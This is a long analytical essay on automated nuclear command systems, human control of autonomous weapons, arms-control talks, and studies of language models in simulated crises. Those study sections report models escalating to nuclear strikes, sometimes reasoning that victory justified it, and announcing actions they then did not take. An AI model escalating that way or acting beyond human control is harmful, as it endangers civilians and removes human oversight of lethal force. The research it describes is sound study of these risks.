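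Russian officers have said that the system outlived the Soviet Union. According to Reader Supported News, the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and a former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved". As reported there, neither commander said whether anyone still staffs the bunker.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, published in August 2019, the American deterrence experts Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested that the United States might need a system of its own. They argued that Russian and Chinese weapons were rapidly reducing the time American leaders would have to respond to an attack. The Nation estimates that leaders could have as little as five minutes to assess an attack by hypersonic missiles. Lowther and McGiffin proposed an AI system "with predetermined response decisions" that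 "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" fast enough to respond in the time available. People would choose the responses in advance, but the system would decide whether an attack was happening.

*America Needs a Dead Hand* (Air University copy) bases its case on deterrence as well as speed, arguing that any failure to detect or assess an attack, or any loss of time to decide, is dangerous and destabilising. The article anticipated comparisons with *Dr. Strangelove*, which readers went on to make. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system.

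Other critics doubted that the machine would work. Luke O'Brien called the proposal "a recipe for disaster" in War on the Rocks, the security website that had published it, and said it overestimated both the threat and what automation could do. A commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank, cited the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, when machines reported an attack and people caught the error. Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, told Motherboard that some of the ideas were good, such as spending more on reconnaissance, but that others belonged in "bad science fictionland".

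The proposal also leaves out how little American retaliation depends on speed. The United States keeps missile submarines hidden at sea, and they would survive an attack that destroyed every missile silo and bomber base. A president who waited an hour could still order them to fire. But an attack could kill everyone with the authority to give that order. A government can reduce that danger without letting software decide, by giving successors in other places the authority to act, as Perimeter did.

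Five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin replied that nobody knows whether the existing system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision. They cited China's nuclear build-up, Russia's threats and North Korea's larger arsenal. These are good reasons to buy better sensors and sturdier communications, but they don't show that a machine would be better than a president at telling a real attack from a false one. Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* warns of a more gradual route to automated command. The Pentagon plans it covers would develop the building blocks of a highly automated command system, though none of them resembled the film computers that start nuclear wars.

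### Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment

No government is known to have made an automated nuclear threat in a real crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested one in surveys and first released the results as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). British participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

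In one version of the story, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, he announced that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed his order. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat, and said whether they would support NATO strikes anyway.

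| Participants | Expected launch if NATO strikes | Support for NATO strikes | Expected accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

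The first survey stated that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might include an override.

The MPs' answers are the most relevant and the hardest to interpret. They thought a launch equally likely under either version, but were less willing to risk it when a machine was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been more cautious because they were less sure of their estimate for the machine, which nobody could reason with. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The nine-point difference represents only about ten of the 117 MPs, and each MP read both versions, which may have made the contrast more noticeable.

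The first survey also leaves it unclear why the threat worked. A target has a reason to obey if obeying makes a launch much less likely. Automation raised people's estimates of a launch by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, but it also raised their estimates of an accidental launch by about 13 points if NATO did not. By those figures, obeying Putin reduced the risk of a launch no more under the automated threat than under the ordinary one. People may have hoped that backing down would end the crisis, and with it the risk of an accident.

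A real government would also have to believe that the override was gone. That is harder to verify than a steering wheel thrown onto the road, because a computer could have a hidden off switch. The leader making the threat has good reason to keep one and deny having it. The surveys avoided this problem by using scenarios in which intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on.

In the experiment, the automated threat protected an invasion. Schwartz and Horowitz write in War on the Rocks that automation is usually discussed as a defence against nuclear attack, but that it could also help an aggressor keep what it has taken. They compare their scenario with the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan moved troops into Indian-held Kashmir and hoped its nuclear weapons would make India accept the incursion, but India fought back. We don't know whether automation would have made Pakistan's threat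 more convincing, but a government that sees commitment as a way to keep the peace should expect others to use it for conquest.

### Prevented attacks and false launches

A government considering a dead hand should weigh the attacks it would prevent against the false launches it would cause. If both failures would do the same harm, automation is worth having only if

a₀ − a₁ > f₁ − f₀

where a₀ and a₁ are the yearly chances of an enemy attack with people in control and with the machine in control, and f₀ and f₁ are the yearly chances of a false launch.

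Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.2 percent a year with people in control, and putting the machine in control halves it. Suppose also that the warning system falsely reports a large attack once every ten years. People would launch in response to one in 1,000 of these false alarms, and the machine to one in 50.

| Yearly chance | People in control | Machine in control |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attack | 0.20% | 0.10% |
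| False launch | 0.01% | 0.20% |
| Either | 0.21% | 0.30% |

The machine prevents half of the attacks but still makes nuclear war more likely. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent with people in control and 14 percent with the machine in control.

To break even, the machine would have to launch in response to no more than about one in 90 false alarms. To be 95 percent confident that it was this reliable, testers would need to see it reject about 270 realistic false alarms without a mistake. At one a decade, that many real ones would take 2,700 years to occur. Testers could simulate alarms instead, but only the kinds they had thought of, and few would have thought of a training exercise loaded by mistake, which caused the 1979 alarm.

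The comparison would favour automation if the yearly chance of attack were 2 percent and automation halved it, because that reduction of one percentage point would easily outweigh the extra false launches. If the two failures would do unequal harm, for example because a false launch meant one missile and an attack meant thousands, the government should multiply each side of the inequality by the harm that failure would do.

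The system's design matters at least as much. A system that launches only after nuclear explosions on its country's territory and lost contact with its leaders should launch by mistake less often than one that acts on radar and satellite warnings, because fewer errors can look like an explosion. But waiting gives up the speed that Lowther and McGiffin wanted. It also doesn't remove the danger, since one of RAND's three scenarios for a launch by Russian forces is that Dead Hand mistakenly indicates an attack.

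Yearly averages also don't show when the risk is highest. RAND notes that analysts generally expect a higher risk of nuclear use during a conventional war or a crisis. A government would probably switch on a system like Perimeter then, when damaged sensors and broken communication links are most likely.

### Language models in simulated crises

A dead hand follows a fixed rule about when to launch. A system that planned a campaign or advised a government during a crisis would also have to judge how far to escalate, and researchers have used simulations to test how language models make that judgment. The political scientist Kenneth Payne, who ran one of the largest of these simulations, writes that no one proposes letting the models make nuclear decisions. The models' advice could still affect the people who make them.

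The early tests, from 2024, used models that are long out of date. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to using nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted with the details of the scenario.

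In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two of the models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Both models moved simultaneously each turn. Each assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender, which Payne scored at −95, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, scored at 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

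Of the models, GPT-5.2 behaved most differently between games with and without deadlines. Without a deadline, the median of its highest action in each game was 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, the median was 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with deadlines. In one game with a deadline, two states competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and won by choosing a tactical nuclear strike, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

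That reasoning comes close to treating victory as the overriding objective, and the rules encouraged it. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a lead of five points won outright. Nuclear combat destroyed armed forces, but no victory condition included civilian deaths. The written scenarios also encouraged this reasoning. One with a deadline included the warning that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, because he used different crises for each type of game.

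The rules may also help explain why no model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. A model that conceded while its opponent pressed on would have lost ground. The mildest action the models took, in 6.9 percent of choices, was to return their forces to where they had started. Real governments sometimes give something up to end a crisis, as Kennedy did in 1962 when he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, but these games had no way to reward such a settlement.

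Not every model followed the prompt. In the scenario that warned of an imminent nuclear attack, Gemini launched a full nuclear war by turn 4. Claude, playing against Gemini in the same scenario, began by returning its forces to their starting positions and wrote that acting on flawed intelligence could trigger the war it was meant to prevent. Claude often threatened cities in other games and used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, but it never attacked a city.

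Payne's results give some support to the argument for commitment. GPT-5.2 had more nuclear power than its opponents in the open-ended games, but they expected restraint from it and kept advancing. An automatic response might have deterred them. However, nuclear moves in general rarely deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 moves.

Payne also concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict when both sides have it. In a game between two copies of Claude, each of which usually did what it had announced, the fighting turned nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But this finding rests on one game for each model, and the other two games don't fit it well. Two copies of GPT-5.2, which also found each other credible, played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, which did not find each other credible, reached the nuclear options on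 the first turn.

The accidents in Payne's games show most clearly the danger of removing an override. Each time a side chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme, and it told only that side about the change. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The probabilities are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. If a government stays one step below catastrophe, a single error can cause it, and in these games nobody could cancel the order.

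### The CSIS and Scale AI benchmark

In August 2026, Benjamin Jensen, Ian Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a much larger test with no opponent or winner. They gave eight models 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising, added sentences about threats to that country's survival, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

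The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of these answers. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, did so least often, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often. Nearly all of these choices were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 percent or more of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

In Payne's simulation, by contrast, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. Part of the gap comes from repetition. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two sides combined. If each choice had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. The rest must have other causes, such as the reward for escalating and the moves of an aggressive opponent. Pressure in the wording alone seems to have less effect. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic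 nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear options by 4.2 points, and the largest increase for any model was 8.3 points.

The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A human adviser whose recommendations changed this much without new information would not be trusted. But consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

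The country the model was advising affected its answers more than the added sentences did. Nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers when it was advising North Korea and 10 percent when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because states differ in their real nuclear policies. They also cannot say whether 8 or 23 percent is high, because they did not ask people the same questions.

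The multiple-choice format may also have hidden better answers. When the researchers reran a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, the models' alternatives tended to combine listed options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A real adviser could also ask for more information or suggest a private message to the other side.

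Comparable evidence about people is scarce. Human players rarely used nuclear weapons in the older war games that Reid Pauly studied, but they had referees, no points to win and several days to think about their roles. A fair comparison would give people and current models the same crisis under the same rules. Newer models have replaced those that Payne tested, and they may be more or less likely to escalate.

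### Reducing escalation through instructions

Some of this behaviour is easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. They scored each country's actions from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation, and ran the 14-day game ten times for each change they tested.

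| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Instruction to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Randomness of answers cut almost to zero | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think through ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last instruction, nuclear actions disappeared. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the average by only 8 percent.

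Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are good evidence that a model's tendency to escalate is not fixed, and that testing a model without careful instructions may exaggerate the danger. They are weaker evidence that instructions make a model safe, because ten runs of one small model can easily miss a rare disaster, and escalation still rose over the 14 days with every change they tested.

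They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. An army that puts winning first would need to know that, because an instruction to de-escalate may make it win less often. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in its open-ended games against the other models and lost all of them, and an officer who saw that record might delete the instruction. A constraint enforced by separate software would be harder to remove on impulse.

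Language models are also unsuitable for commitment because they are inconsistent. A threat that nobody can stop is supposed to make the enemy certain of what will happen, but even a model's owners cannot predict what it will do if it gives a nuclear answer in some runs and not in others. A fixed rule like Perimeter's would be more predictable, but without the official in the bunker, the system would launch in response to any false alarm that met its conditions.

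## Whether restraint survives a rival who does not share it

A government that keeps people in charge of its weapons cannot be sure that its enemy will do the same. According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), British defence officials are considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

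The official was arguing that if one side removes its human checks and acts faster, the other side must follow or lose. The corps commander at the river town could hear the same argument from her staff. If the force on the far bank used a system that struck without approval, they could tell her that every minute she spent on review gave the enemy a minute to fire unopposed.

### When one side has to follow

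Suppose two rival armies each decide whether to keep or remove human checks. If only one removes them, it gains *g* from its extra speed and the other loses *l*. An army that removes its checks also causes accidents, such as strikes on friendly troops or an unintended escalation. It loses *a* from these accidents, and its rival loses *b*. The table gives the result for one army.

| | Rival keeps checks | Rival removes checks |
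|---|---|---|
| Army keeps checks | 0 | −l − b |
| Army removes checks | g − a | −a − b |

If both armies remove their checks, neither is faster than the other, and each suffers from its own accidents and its rival's. If its rival keeps its checks, an army gains by removing its own only when g is greater than a. If the rival removes them, the army gains by doing the same only when l is greater than a. Here are three cases in which a and b are both 4.

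| g | l | Best choice if the rival keeps checks | Best choice if the rival removes checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Remove (6 against 0) | Remove (−8 against −14) |
| 2 | 10 | Keep (0 against −2) | Remove (−8 against −14) |
| 2 | 2 | Keep (0 against −2) | Keep (−6 against −8) |

When speed brings a large advantage (g and l both at 10), each army removes its checks whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up at −8 when they would have been at 0 if both had kept their checks. When speed brings little advantage (g and l both at 2), an army should keep its checks even if it is certain the enemy has none, because removing them would only add its own accidents to the enemy's.

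The British official's prediction of what adversaries will do therefore gives Britain a reason to follow them only if being slower would harm Britain more than the accidents would.

An army that cares only about winning will also tend to set *a* too low, because it does not count the civilians its accidents kill. If *a* falls from 4 to 1 in the last row, removing the checks becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Two such armies could race each other for an advantage too small to justify the deaths.

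There are no reliable measurements of g, l or a for a real war, but they clearly differ between levels of decision. Air defence is the strongest case for deciding quickly, yet the rival's checks hardly matter there, because a missile arrives just as fast whether a person or a machine chose its target. Similarly, jamming would make Ukraine want drones that can attack without a radio link even if a Russian officer approved every Russian strike.

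When a system recommends targets, approving them faster helps only until the army runs short of something else, such as missiles. An army that can fire 300 missiles a day gains little by approving 1,000 targets a day. It could also keep up with a faster rival by assigning more reviewers. Planning software may finish a campaign plan in a minute, but the brigades still have to wait for fuel. In nuclear decisions, a government with submarines hidden at sea loses little by deciding slowly, while an accident could destroy the country.

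### Why an override is hard to verify

Trust matters most in the row with g at 2 and l at 10. Each army would rather keep its checks if the other does, but not if the other has removed them. If r is the chance that the rival has removed its checks, keeping them is worth −14r on average, and removing them is worth −2(1 − r) − 8r. Keeping them is better as long as r is below 25 percent.

An army would find it hard to estimate r for its rival. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's missile bases and count warheads. But an override consists largely of software and practice, so a rival could have an operator approve each strike while an inspector watched, then change the setting after the inspector left. With the Altius drone, a new procedure would be enough. A working radio link shows that someone could send a command to stop, but not that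 the software would obey or that anyone is watching.

Inspectors could ask to read the software, but few armies would let a rival read code that might reveal how to fool their sensors. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program, could prove that a weapon still carried the version inspectors had approved. But inspectors would need to check it during a war, when armies are least likely to let them in. The fingerprint also would not show whether analysts were spending 20 seconds or ten minutes on each target.

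In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed checking attacks after they happen. Armies would keep sealed records of each attack, including the operator's decision, and deposit only the digital fingerprints of those records with an international body. If someone questioned an attack, the army would have to produce the record, and the fingerprint would reveal any tampering. This could show that a person pressed the button, and perhaps how long they had looked at the screen. The method depends on the army handing over the record, and on outsiders knowing which attacks to ask about.

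Inspection does not have to be very good to be useful. Suppose an army thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival has removed its checks, and that an inspection would detect the removal 60 percent of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance falls to about 21 percent (0.16 ÷ 0.76), which is below the 25 percent threshold. But this estimate applies only to the day of the inspection. The rival could remove its checks afterward by changing a setting, which takes less time than building a missile.

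A treaty could instead regulate features that inspectors can see. A ban on attack drones with no communications link would cover the type that Russia reportedly used in Zaporizhzhia, and investigators could check wreckage for compliance. The ban would not cover a drone that has a link but operates without it.

### What governments say and do

If Britain lifted its requirement, the change would fit poorly with its objection to systems that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement". Ministers could still argue that choosing the area and the type of target counts as involvement. Semafor reports that other NATO countries are also debating whether to relax such constraints. The debate in London is weak evidence that Britain will change its rule.

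The United States has fewer restrictions to relax, since its directive on autonomous weapons never required a person to approve each strike. Semafor reports an American push for fully autonomous AI-guided weapons, but also a senior special operations officer's warning that troops need to make sure AI uses force only where they intend.

Russia has long argued at the UN that existing law is enough and that each state should decide for itself how to keep human control. Israel also considers existing law sufficient. In 2022 China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features, including that they kill indiscriminately and that nobody can stop them once they have started. On the usual reading, the ban applies only to weapons with all five features, so an army could escape it by fitting an off switch that it never intended to use.

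### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to impose restraint on an army. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. In January 2026 the Pentagon's new AI strategy called for its contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

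Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a statement on 26 February. He accepted that the government, not a company, makes military decisions, and wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. But he thought today's models were too unreliable to control them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve the models' reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

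Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said publicly that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' use of its products. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures because she thought the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. Both rulings were provisional, and neither court decided whether fully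 autonomous weapons are safe enough to use.

Neither side said it wanted Claude to run a fully autonomous weapon now, but they disagreed about who should set the limit. Amodei argued, in effect, that a is still larger than g. The Pentagon was concerned that a contractor might refuse a use in the middle of a war, when the department had no time to find another supplier. That is a reasonable concern about any private veto, even when the restriction itself is sensible.

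The competitive argument also applies to companies. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's decision. The wording it published bars the department from using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit would shrink if the department relaxed its policy, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. If a rival accepts looser terms, a company that refuses them may lose the contract without keeping AI out of the weapon.

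### The review conference in Geneva

States tried to agree on a common rule at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The conference ran from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November.

A large majority wanted binding rules. On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the convention's parties to start negotiating an instrument. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China abstained. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate. By the conference, around 100 supported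 binding rules on a fairly short timetable, according to Khaama Press.

The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), compares the main proposals with the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11.

| Proposal or decision | What states would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
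| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Final decision | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American paper argued that states could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians.

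*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night in detail. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, and some of his account rests on what delegates reportedly said behind closed doors. At about two in the morning, the draft told states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

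The group of government experts that will write the instrument next meets in March 2027. In 2028 it must recommend whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters the path to a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed". That is accurate, but the group also works by consensus, so the same states can block a binding protocol in 2028. The new mandate is still a small advance on the group's previous one, which was only to agree on the elements of an instrument.

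The experts adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September, their chair told a United Nations meeting. According to 日本時事新聞, the elements call on states to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, to limit their targets, duration and area, and to make it possible to stop or disable them where feasible. Every state in the group accepted this, including the United States and Russia. But "where feasible" lets each army decide when an override would be too great a disadvantage, and the competitive argument applies to that decision.

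States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, such as in the General Assembly, where decisions are made by majority vote and no single country could block negotiations. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. 日本時事新聞 points out that a protocol without North Korea, Russia, China or the United States would restrict Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. In 2024 the Japanese government said it wanted effective rules that included the countries with the most advanced technology.

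That objection is strongest when a state that keeps checks alone would be at a serious disadvantage. Where the harm from accidents outweighs the benefit of speed, Japan would lose little by joining a treaty first, since it would want to keep its checks anyway. A treaty could also reassure rivals who both joined. Some weapons agreements have worked with incomplete membership. States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in war, and by May 2026 it had 111 parties. But armies had other ways to do what blinding lasers would have done, and many armies think autonomy will be far more useful.

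### Why nuclear pledges came more easily

States that could not agree on the word "negotiate" in Geneva have been much more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and North Korea.

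Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in what they cover. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American summary. The Lima wording is narrower because it leaves out the information on which a leader bases that decision.

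The US defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy, with no penalty for ignoring it. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred federal money for any system that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The White House's own rule on keeping a human in the loop probably lapsed in 2026, but a presidential memorandum cannot repeal the defence act.

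The payoff table helps explain why these promises came more easily. A country with missile submarines gains little from launching a few minutes sooner, and an accidental launch could be the worst event in its history, so it has good reason to keep a person in charge even if its rival does not. Leaders also have a personal reason to agree, since the promise protects their authority. A ban on autonomous drones, by contrast, would take away a weapon their generals want to use next year.

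The promises were also easy to make because they came with no inspections and required nobody to give up a weapon. Nuclear-armed states are far less willing to agree to proposals that would require them to sacrifice something. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus. In October, Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* reported that China and Russia had voted against a resolution seeking to abolish nuclear weapons, and that the United States and France had abstained.

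Large gaps would remain even if every government kept its word. Jensen and colleagues warn that language models may shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers. A president who had four minutes, one recommendation and a summary written by software would satisfy the wording from Lima. The Soviet official in Perimeter's bunker would arguably satisfy it too, because "human control" doesn't specify which human, or what that person must know.

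The pledges also don't cover conventional weapons that could start a nuclear crisis. Suppose a campaign planner orders a strike on a radar because it guides the enemy's air defences, but the enemy also uses that radar to watch for nuclear missiles. No machine has decided to use a nuclear weapon, so the planner's government has kept its promise. But the enemy's leaders have lost part of their warning system and may conclude that a nuclear attack is on its way.
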